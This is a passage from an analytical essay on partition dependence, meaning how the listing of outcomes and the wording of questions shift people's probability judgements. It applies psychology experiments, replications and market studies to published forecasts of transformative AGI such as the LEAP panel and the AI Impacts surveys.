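A forecaster faces the same choice with AGI. She can treat periods of time as cells on one long list, all with equal shares, which requires guessing when history will end. Or she can treat them as successive trials that stop at the first success, which requires deciding when history began and whether all centuries count the same. If years count in proportion to economic growth, as in one of Davidson's calculations, the time from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to about 220 modern years. Adding the 64 years from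 1956 to 2020 brings the total to about 284. The time-invariant rule would then give a 26% chance that the decisive event happens in the next hundred years, counted at the modern pace.

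## Do people's probabilities follow the way outcomes are listed?

Psychologists have found that people unintentionally lean towards dividing probability equally, as a neutral prior does by design, and that their probabilities depend on the list of outcomes a question brings to mind. Most published probabilities for transformative AGI are human judgements, so asking experts instead of counting scenarios may not avoid partition dependence.

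### Two questions about Sunday

In the standard experiment, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*) asked the same question in two ways. One wording asks how probable it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, Sunday hotter or not, with an equal share of 1/2 each. The other asks how probable it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes with an equal share of 1/7 each.

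In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) asked 94 students three probability questions, using a yes-or-no wording and a wording that listed the possible outcomes. Students answered 1/2 in 19% of responses to the yes-or-no wording and 8% of responses to the list wording. They answered one divided by the number of outcomes in the list in 49% of responses to the list wording and 19% of responses to the yes-or-no wording.

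Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the list wording simply makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. A yes-or-no question still suggests 1/2, but counting days suggests 5/7, so this time the list wording should raise the answers. It raised the average from 61% to 72%.

Another 73 participants had some evidence. They read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and estimated her chance of an offer. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that compared her with the other applicants.

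In the last experiment, 144 people chose between a sure payment and a larger one that depended on a particular company having the best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the list wording. The difference only just passed a lenient statistical test.

### What the replication found

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five experiments with 603 American adults, recruited online and randomly assigned to one of two wordings. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick whichever test gave the best result. The table shows their averages.

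| Event | Equal share, yes-or-no wording | Equal share, list wording | Average answer, yes-or-no wording | Average answer, list wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 14% | 28% | 25% |
| IBM has the day's best-performing stock of the 30 in the Dow | 50% | 3% | 20% | 18% |
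| The week's warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| K.T. gets one of 10 offers made to 100 applicants | 50% | 10% | 60% | 48% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but they are much smaller than the differences between the equal shares. The Sunday, weekday and K.T. results passed both of the main statistical tests, the lacrosse result passed one, and the IBM result passed neither. Only the K.T. effect was about as large as in the original. The bet on IBM did not replicate, since 21% took it with the yes-or-no wording and 24% with the list wording. These participants chose between imaginary payments, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich paid some of theirs according to their choices.

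Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but this depends on a rule that they report adding after they collected the data. Their registered plan required support in at least three of the four experiments. They reached three by counting the experiment with the Sunday, lacrosse and IBM questions as a success because two of its three questions showed the effect. Without that experiment the count is two out of four, which their plan would class as mixed. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also records the outcome as mixed.

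Ding and Feldman suggest that financial questions may work differently. Another possible explanation is that both groups had the same list in mind. Unlike the original experimenters, Ding and Feldman told everyone how many teams were in the lacrosse league. They also reminded everyone before the bet that the Dow has 30 stocks, and because the questions came in random order, many participants saw that reminder before they estimated IBM's chances. Among participants who estimated IBM's chances first, the two groups' averages did differ, at 22% and 14%, but the difference passed only one of two stricter tests.

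The Sunday answers also suggest that people can find a natural list of outcomes themselves. Even with the yes-or-no wording, 34% of participants answered within five percentage points of 1/7. The possible futures of AI have no obvious number like the seven days of a week, so a forecaster may depend more on a list that someone else provides.

### A weighted average of equal shares and evidence

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, often list possible events and ask experts to assign each a probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that experts typically start with equal probabilities for the listed events and then adjust them too little. Across five experiments, they found this effect for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity, and even among leading experts in decision analysis.

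A simple model expresses this as a weighted average:

judged probability = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*) × *e*

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, *e* is the estimate the person would give from the evidence alone, and *w* is the weight the person puts on equal shares. The list has no effect if *w* is 0, and if *w* is 1 the person ignores the evidence and follows the principle of indifference.

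Suppose a group of forecasters has evidence that supports a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and *w*, the weight they give to an even split across the listed outcomes, is 0.3. If they are asked a yes-or-no question, they answer 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. A similar group is given five outcomes: arrival by 2043, later arrival, a ban, technical failure and a catastrophe. It gives arrival by 2043 a probability of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

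An analyst who sees only these two answers can work backwards. The evidence contributes the same amount to both, so the difference between them comes entirely from the equal shares:

*w* = (0.22 − 0.13)/(1/2 − 1/5) = 0.3

She can then remove the pull from either answer. For the yes-or-no question, this gives *e* = (0.22 − 0.15)/0.7 = 10%. Averaging the two answers would give 17.5%, which is too high because both lists pull the answer upwards.

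If *k* of the *n* outcomes on a list count as transformative, their combined equal share is *k*/*n* instead of 1/*n*. In the running example, splitting "No takeoff" into three causes lowers the neutral prior from 2/3 to 2/5, a drop of 27 percentage points. With *w* at 0.3, a person's judged probability would drop by only 8 points.

The same calculation applied to Ding and Feldman's averages gives a weight of 0.15 for Sunday, 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.04 for IBM, 0.47 for the weekday and 0.31 for K.T. The same people answered all five questions, so *w* can't be a fixed trait that an analyst measures once and reuses. It is also hard to measure. Even with 603 participants, the margin of error for Sunday spans about 0.05 to 0.24, and using medians instead of averages raises the weight to about 0.25.

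Correcting the Sunday answers gives an evidence-based estimate of 29%, about twice the probability Sunday would have if all seven days were similar. The correction removes only the effect of the wording, so the estimate may still contain other mistakes.

A weight of 0.15 could also mean either that everyone leans slightly towards equal shares or that 15% of people state the equal share while the rest ignore it. The list wording increased the proportion of Sunday answers near 1/7 from 34% to 48% compared with the yes-or-no wording, and reduced the proportion near 1/2 from 19% to 11%. This suggests that at least some people switch from one equal share to the other. If so, subtracting the average pull from one person's answer could make it worse.

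### Is the weight the same for every list?

The correction assumes that *w* stays the same when the list changes. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a mathematical model of how people judge probabilities, gives a reason for doubt. In a simplified version of its explanation, people bring some examples to mind, count how many include the event, and combine the count with an even prior. If *h* of *N* examples include the event and the prior adds *a* imaginary examples for each of the *n* outcomes, the answer is

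(*h* + *a*)/(*N* + *na*)

With two outcomes and *a* = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It is also a weighted average of *h*/*N* and the equal share 1/*n*, with a weight of *na*/(*N* + *na*) on the equal share. This weight is larger when people have fewer examples, which fits the finding that people who know less rely more on equal shares. But the weight also grows with the length of the list.

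Suppose someone thinks of ten examples, one of which includes the event, and *a* is 1. She answers 2/12, or 17%, to a yes-or-no question and 2/15, or 13%, when there are five outcomes. The weight on equal shares doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. An analyst who assumed a constant weight would calculate an evidence-based estimate of 12.5% instead of 10%. That is closer to 10% than either answer, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the model.

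Another method combines several answers to the same kind of question. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, start from a similar linear model and look for ways to reduce partition dependence. In the simple model above, every answer includes the same constant, *w*/2, which cancels when one answer is subtracted from another. If the evidence supports 10% for arrival by 2043 and 40% by 2060, and *w* is 0.3, people answer 22% and 43% to two yes-or-no questions. Subtracting gives 21% for arrival between the two dates, while asking about that period directly would give 36%, because the direct answer includes the constant. Dividing the 21% by 1 − *w* gives 30%, the probability the evidence supports.

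### Unpacking

Listing outcomes can also change people's answers by reminding them of possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built their support theory (1994) around this effect. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description gains support when it mentions specific possibilities. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*)/(*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

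where *s* is the support for each description. Unpacking an event into named parts tends to increase its total support, even though the event itself stays the same.

In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

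Suppose a person's support is 6 for "Takeoff" and 4 for "No takeoff", so she gives a takeoff a probability of 60%. She then splits "No takeoff" into a ban, technical failure and a catastrophe, with supports of 3, 2 and 2. These add up to 7, so her probability of a takeoff falls to 6/13, or 46%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, develop a related theory of choice in which a person gives weight to the events that a description explicitly lists. The weight of an event can differ from the sum of the weights of its parts, so splitting the event can change its total weight. They suggest that the theory could also describe people who fail to foresee some possibilities.

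Support theory predicts that the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to 100%, because it divides the support for each by their combined support. Ding and Feldman asked for both probabilities and found that the averages generally did add up to 100%, except with the list wording for IBM, where they added up to about 94%. But the same people answered both questions one after the other, so many may have subtracted their first answer from 100% to get the second.

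### Fault trees and the catch-all

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied unpacking in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. They asked people to estimate how likely different causes were when a car fails to start. With a short list, experienced mechanics gave a 22% probability to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the researchers listed the starting system, the ignition and other specific causes separately, mechanics gave those same causes a total of 44%. The mechanics had worked with cars for about 15 years on average and knew that ignitions fail, but they gave these causes too little weight when they weren't listed separately.

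This is strong evidence that people assign too little probability to a catch-all cell, as Steinhardt did in his basketball forecast. Mechanics at least know what belongs in that cell, whereas a forecaster listing AI scenarios has no complete list to check hers against.

The result doesn't show why the probability rose, though. The short list had four branches, including the remainder, and the full list had seven, four of which came from the remainder. Equal shares would therefore give the remainder 25% on the short list and 57% on the full one, and a partial pull towards those figures would also raise its probability. Fox and Clemen argue that reminders can't fully explain effects of this kind, because they also found partition dependence for ranges of a number, where there are no forgotten causes to recall. Similarly, people answering the Sunday question don't need to be reminded of the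 other days of the week.

Support theory and the pull towards equal shares make different predictions when someone adds detail to a scenario without splitting it. Suppose a list has three AI scenarios and its author expands "Solving Intelligence" from one sentence to two vivid pages. The scenario's equal share is still 1/3, so the pull towards equal shares gives no reason for its probability to rise. Support theory does, because the longer story may bring to mind more ways of reaching superintelligence. Conversely, dividing a range of possible dates into arbitrary shorter periods changes the equal shares but adds no information about AI.

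### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In scenario planning, organisations imagine several detailed futures to avoid fixing on one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such exercises on experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists on Canada, for example, considered ways in which the country might hold together or Quebec might leave. After working through detailed scenarios, they gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over one.

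The exercises most affected experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes. Hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, more easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit it. Open-mindedness is usually an advantage in forecasting, but here it led people to find too many futures plausible at once.

Totals above one fit support theory well, since each scenario gains support while the expert thinks about it. However, the pull towards equal shares can also produce them. Someone who judges five scenarios in separate yes-or-no questions will lean towards 1/2 on each. With *w* at 0.3, her answers add up to 5 × 0.15 + 0.7 = 1.45, even if her evidence-based estimates add up to one.

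Making the probabilities add up to 100% removes the contradiction, but they can still depend on how the scenarios are listed. Suppose an expert gives 60% to a takeoff and 20%, 30% and 30% to three reasons why there might not be one, for a total of 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 puts the takeoff at 43%. If she had instead given 40% to a single "No takeoff" scenario, her total would have been 100% and the takeoff would have stayed at 60%.

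### Do knowledge and experience help?

In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether learning removes the effect. Participants watched a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some colours and shapes appeared more often than others. They then judged how likely particular colours or shapes were. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal share for each possible value, so learning from observation reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

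Participants who were more confident in what they had learned generally gave answers less influenced by equal shares. But when the experimenters made the equal shares especially obvious, confident participants were influenced as much as anyone else. The list affected answers only if it was obvious when the question was asked, whether or not it had been obvious during learning. So a forecaster who has studied AI for years without any list of scenarios could still be influenced by one she sees when she writes down her probability.

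Fox and Clemen also found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, but the leading decision analysts still showed it, so knowing about probability is not enough to prevent it. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found a similar pattern in choices in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. People spread money and other choices across whatever groups the options came in, and experience weakened this tendency. But Ding and Feldman mention a study in which experienced human-resources professionals still chose job applicants who varied more on whichever trait the researchers had used to group them. Variety can be a sensible goal in itself, so these studies of choices are only indirect evidence about probabilities.

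People may keep counting possibilities even after they get new information. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable events, cross out those that new information excludes, and count what is left. Suppose someone gives Aaronson and Barak's five worlds 1/5 each and then learns of a breakthrough that rules out AI-Fizzle. By counting, she would raise each of the other four to 1/4, even though a breakthrough that large would probably make the worlds with the most powerful machines more likely than the rest.

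### Do markets remove the effect?

A market might do better than individuals, because traders who spot a mispriced outcome can profit by correcting it. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann et al., 2013) tested for partition dependence in four sets of markets. Two were experiments, one lasting two hours and the other several weeks.

In the longer experiment, volunteers traded claims on how many games basketball teams would win in the 2006 NBA playoffs and how many goals football teams would score in the World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes one group that could trade separate claims on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 games and 8–11 games, and another that had a single claim on 4–11 games. The two narrower claims together cost more than the single one, so splitting the range made the same outcome look more likely.

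Someone trading in both groups could have made an easy profit. For example, if the two narrow claims sold for $3 and $4 and the wide one for $6, she could sell both narrow claims, buy the wide one, and keep $1 whatever happened. But volunteers traded only within their own group, so each market could be consistent within itself and still disagree with the other.

The evidence from existing markets is less direct. Prices in 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics were consistent with a pull towards equal shares, although many of the traders were professionals. Bets on horses, in data covering 6.3 million starts, were also consistent with this pull, because people overestimated long shots more in races with fewer runners. A horse with a true 5% chance has an equal share of 20% in a field of five and 9% in a field of eleven. If *w* is 0.1, bettors would put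 its chance at 6.5% in the smaller field and 5.4% in the larger.

This comparison is fair only between horses that win equally often, since having fewer rivals normally improves a horse's chances. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a special explanation might account for any one of their four results, but they argue that no alternative explains all four. The experiments support this argument because the researchers controlled how the outcomes were split. Real money and competition therefore don't reliably remove partition dependence.

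### Do interval answers help?

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, and their answers still depended on the partition. People could avoid this by giving the same range for both wordings. For example, someone who doesn't know whether to think of two outcomes or seven could say that Sunday's chance of being the hottest day is between 1/7 and 1/2.

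A range protects against partition dependence only if it covers the probabilities people would reach from other reasonable lists. If a person takes a probability from one list and adds a margin on either side, starting from a different list will move the whole range.

### A one-off event decades away

None of these experiments involved anything quite like transformative AGI. Most used events that would be settled within days or months, or frequencies that the experimenters controlled. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* comes closest in subject matter. It asked people about real possibilities, such as Greece being forced out of the European Union within ten years. People answered readily and broadly agreed on which events were more likely.

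But their probabilities often contradicted one another. When people judged the chance that two events would both happen, they tended to average the separate probabilities. Someone who gives one event 60% and another 20% might say 40% for both, although the chance of both can't exceed 20%. That study shows that we can't assume people's probabilities for distant one-off events follow the rules of probability. It doesn't measure partition dependence, because it did not vary the list of outcomes.

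There are good reasons to expect the way outcomes are listed to affect people's probabilities more for transformative AGI than for the weather. People are more inclined to divide probability equally among the listed outcomes when they know less, and nobody has seen transformative AGI arrive. Forecasters also get no feedback on this question for decades, so they can't learn from their mistakes. But someone who has thought about AI for years may have a settled number and repeat it however the question is worded. The IBM results are another reason not to assume that the effect appears everywhere.

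The lists discussed earlier produced neutral priors for transformative AGI from 1/3 to 3/4, a difference of 42 percentage points. If forecasters gave equal shares the weights implied by the five questions in Ding and Feldman's replication, the same lists would move their answers by roughly 2 to 20 points. Most people's judgements would then depend on the list much less than a neutral prior does, but at the upper end the list could still turn a 40% forecast into a 60% one.

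Some of that movement might be reasonable. An experiment assigns wordings to participants at random, so the wording contains no information about the event. Outside the laboratory, somebody chose the list, and a reader may sensibly infer that an informed author found each scenario worth including. For example, a reader who sees three kinds of government ban on a list could conclude that bans are a real possibility. In the weighted-average model, this inference would change *e* as well as the equal shares, so comparing two lists would no longer isolate *w*.

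Researchers can already measure partition dependence in forecasts of transformative AGI by randomly giving similar forecasters different lists of scenarios with the same definition and deadline. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from the lists. Researchers would have to wait to learn which forecasts were more accurate.

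## How have scenario lists and question wording shaped published AI forecasts?

Published AI forecasts rarely include a randomised comparison of scenario lists. Most organisers gave every forecaster the same scenarios, so readers have to judge the list's effect from the answers and from other forecasts with different wording or deadlines.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys LEAP, a standing panel of AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and unusually accurate forecasters. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) reported the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question set out three scenarios for the end of 2030.

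In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. AI counts as having a capability if it can perform as reliably as a person at the same monetary cost, even if nobody uses it.

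The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The rapid scenario resembles transformative AGI, but 23% is not a probability of transformative AGI by 2030, because the panelists were asked which scenario would best match the world. A world slightly closer to rapid than to moderate would count as rapid even if there was still a lot of human work AI couldn't do.

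### A share of panelists is not a probability

The Institute first announced the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal showed why a scenario's probability can differ from the percentage of panelists expected to choose it.

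Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

We can also work backwards from her prediction to her probability of rapid progress. If she predicts a share of 23% and expects those voting rates, her probability is about 4%. If she makes the same prediction but expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, her probability is 23%. We can't tell from her answer alone which she expects.

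The Institute scores answers by squared error, so a respondent's best answer is the expected share of panelists who will pick "rapid". This equals the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick "rapid". A careful respondent therefore does report a probability, but it depends on her opinion of the panel as well as her opinion of AI.

Probably few respondents were this careful. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster (someone with a record of exceptional accuracy) who took part, later admitted that he had misread the question. titotal suspects that others did too, and concludes that nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering.

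The Institute asked about the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas a vote produces a number that can be used to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that someone who will always call progress rapid can still usefully predict what his peers will say. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable but also wanted a direct question about progress.

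By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected its report and its announcement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger said that the correction affected one question in a long report and did not greatly change the main findings.

### Did the list leave out slow progress?

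Bouchard (2025), who first noticed this error, had started with a different complaint, that the slow scenario is already very ambitious. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, she described that scenario as AGI or nearly AGI. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. She thought that with nothing slower on the list, respondents might take the slow scenario as a minimum and adjust their other answers to it.

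Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, because the slow scenario is still the closest of the three if AI stagnates. He said that a longer list would have tired respondents, and that other questions covered lower outcomes. But he agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it presented the results, and promised to add them.

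Murphy is right that the list has no logical gap. Every possible level of progress has a closest scenario, so the phrase "best matching" makes the three descriptions cover every outcome without overlapping, apart from ties. But this doesn't resolve the worry about respondents' judgements, because the mechanics who underestimated unlisted causes of a car's failure also had a category that covered those causes.

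Some parts of the slow scenario are more ambitious than others. Bouchard's best example of an ambitious part is household robots. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, though that question had stricter conditions than the scenario. The software part now looks much less demanding. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more 80% of the time on a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. The slow scenario requires AI to complete only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs, although freelance work may be messier than benchmark tasks. Murphy reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

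Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, argued that the answers were evidence against a serious bias, because respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had considered it a very high bar. Bouchard replied that if 95% had chosen it, someone could equally have said that respondents had seen through the wording. She was right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters.

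If the Institute replaced the slow scenario with stagnation in a second version, even a perfectly consistent forecaster would change her answers. Suppose progress is measured from 0 to 10, with the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at 3, 6 and 9. A world at 4 best matches "slow", but with stagnation at 0 in its place, the same world would best match "moderate". Adding stagnation as a fourth scenario avoids this, because it splits the range that best matched "slow" and leaves the ranges for "moderate" and "rapid" unchanged.

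The Institute could then randomly assign panelists a list of three or four scenarios and compare the total probability they give to slow progress or less. Consistent forecasters would give the same total with either list. But dividing probability equally among the scenarios would make that total 1/3 with three scenarios and 1/2 with four. The weighted-average model of anchoring, with a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, therefore predicts that answers would be five percentage points higher with the four-scenario list. Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the Institute would publish more about them.

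In the LEAP dispute, both a forecaster and the report mistook a predicted share for a probability. There is some evidence that the missing scenario also changed the answers, but so far no proof.

### The same scenarios in a later survey

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave other groups the same three scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. This time they asked for the probability that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match. The table compares the average answers with LEAP's.

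| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (predicted share of panelists) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

All the later groups gave the slow scenario at least ten points more than LEAP's experts had, and the rapid scenario roughly five to ten points less. The change of question could explain this. If people expect some panelists to call progress rapid whatever happens, they will predict a larger share for "rapid" than the probability they assign to it, and a smaller share for "slow".

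But the respondents changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. When Karger and colleagues compared economic forecasts from the two projects, LEAP's experts expected somewhat higher growth in every scenario. Their median forecasts for the years to 2030 were 2.3% a year with slow progress and 4.0% with rapid progress, compared with 2.0% and 3.5% in the newer survey. LEAP may have more people who expect a lot from AI.

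Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. Among AI experts, a quarter gave the slow scenario 16.5% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. With this much variation, reliably detecting a five-point difference caused by the choice of list would take roughly 600 people per list, but the newer survey had only 121 experts in total.

The weights on the scenarios matter little for some forecasts, such as economic growth. The economists' median forecasts of annual growth to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. These are close enough that the weighted average is about 2.5% with the economists' own probabilities and about 2.6% with either LEAP's averages or equal shares. But the probability of the rapid scenario is 14% with the economists' weights, 23% with LEAP's and 33% with equal shares. A forecast of transformative AGI is much more like this probability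 than like the growth forecast, so the choice of weights matters more for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the scenarios mainly as conditions for other forecasts. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts can make these forecasts without giving the scenarios probabilities, but their answers still depend on how the scenarios are described. An expert who imagines stagnation will make a different forecast from one who imagines capable assistants and household robots.

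### A repeated question and a clearer one

Murphy referred Bouchard to another LEAP question, which has more options at the low end. It uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The panel first estimated in summer 2025 where AI would rank by 2040, and did so again in April and May 2026.

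According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts now give Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%, which leaves 30% for Level 7 and below. Experts therefore put most of their probability on large effects even when the list includes small ones. This is some evidence against the idea that LEAP's experts sound optimistic about AI only because they had no pessimistic option, but these forecasts are about society in 2040, not what AI can do in 2030.

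Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. When the list stays the same, a constant pull towards equal shares can't produce a rise, and it would make a real rise look smaller. With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, the experts' rise of 0.20 would correspond to a rise of 0.29 in their evidence-based estimates. Repeating a question can therefore show a change of opinion even when the list distorts the level.

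The same survey included a better-worded question, in which the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The answer is clearly a probability because the question has a yes-or-no outcome. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This is a lower threshold than transformative AGI because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost.

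The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and a median year of 2050 if it happens. The year applies only to the 80% of cases in which a majority agrees before 2100, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, rather than 50%. By the same reasoning, the experts' 25% point of 2039 corresponds to about 20%. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions needn't come from the same person.

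### Five worlds, two sets of forecasts

In one snapshot of the Metaculus question on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, the probabilities were, from largest to smallest, 27.1%, 24.7%, 20%, 16.5% and 11.8%. In a Manifold snapshot from another date, they were 38%, 36%, 10%, 9% and 7%. Metaculus's figures differ from an equal share of 20% by about 5 percentage points on average, and Manifold's by about 14.

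The Metaculus figures could have come from forecasters who started at 20% for each option and moved a little, or from forecasters who ignored the number of options and found the evidence inconclusive. In the weighted-average model, every option gets at least *w*/5, so *w* can be at most five times the smallest probability. For Metaculus, that is 5 × 11.8%, or 0.59, and any weight from 0 to 0.59 fits the snapshot. At 0, the evidence-based probabilities are the published ones, and at 0.59 they range from 0% to about 37%.

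Near-equal averages can also hide strong opinions. Suppose forecasters split into five equal camps, and each camp gives 80% to a different one of five worlds and 5% to each of the others. The average is 20% for every world, although no forecaster thinks the worlds are equally likely.

Manifold's figures show that people given a list of five options don't necessarily put about 20% on each. The list may still have influenced traders, since a weight of up to 0.35 on an equal split would fit their prices. The gap between the sites can't be used to measure that influence, because their deadlines are a century apart and different people answered at different times.

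To separate the two explanations, a researcher could randomly assign forecasters to two versions of the question with the same deadline. One group would see all five worlds, and the other would see four, with Futurama and AI-Dystopia merged into one world in which AI transforms society but remains a tool. People who are merely uncertain should give the merged world the same probability that the first group gives the two worlds combined. People drawn to equal shares should give it less, because an equal share is 25% for one world out of four and 40% for two out of five. If *w* is 0.3, the difference would be 4.5 percentage points.

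A difference between the groups would show that the list affected their answers, but not why. Two vivid stories may bring more possibilities to mind than one general description, as in the experiments on unpacking. The researcher could test this with a third group that sees one merged world whose description includes both stories. If its answers match the five-world group's, the stories are the more likely cause of the difference, and if they match the four-world group's, the number of options is more likely.

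### Every task or every occupation?

The largest known wording effect in AI timelines comes from asking about tasks rather than occupations, not from a list of scenarios. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks some of them when machines will be able to outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

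This 69-year gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the difference can't be a fluke of one sample.

The survey paper calls the result surprising and does not identify its cause. The two sets of questions differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, followed questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded respondents how hard some jobs are to automate. Some respondents may also have thought that automating an occupation includes physical work or requires employers to adopt the machines,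 although the question was about feasibility.

Researchers were randomly assigned one of the two versions, so the gap is strong evidence that the questions as a whole affected their answers. It isn't evidence of partition dependence, because neither version offered a longer list of outcomes. The series about particular jobs comes closest, since it resembles unpacking, but the survey can't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the versions.

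A forecaster who wants to use these answers as a prior for transformative AGI has to decide whether "nearly all economically valuable work" means nearly all tasks or nearly all jobs. The answers give a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, where earlier summaries had shown only those about tasks. This uses more of the data and keeps the earlier date from representing the whole survey. But the combined date depends on how much weight each wording gets, and weighting them equally is a choice, like giving every scenario on a list the same probability.

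Even the units people answer in can change a forecast. Bouchard cites a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds in the form "1 in *X*" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Murphy reasonably objected that this reflects a special difficulty in measuring very low probabilities. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance can hardly express that in whole percentages. Most forecasts of transformative AGI are in a range where percentages work well, so they probably won't shift by anything close to that factor.

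### Scenarios written for policymakers

Governments and think tanks also publish lists of AI futures, often for purposes other than forecasting. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030, from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to "AI Disappoints". It offered them to help officials plan, not as predictions, and gave them no probabilities. If a reader treated them as equally likely and decided that only "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" contained transformative AGI, her prior for 2030 would be 20% because the office chose to write five scenarios.

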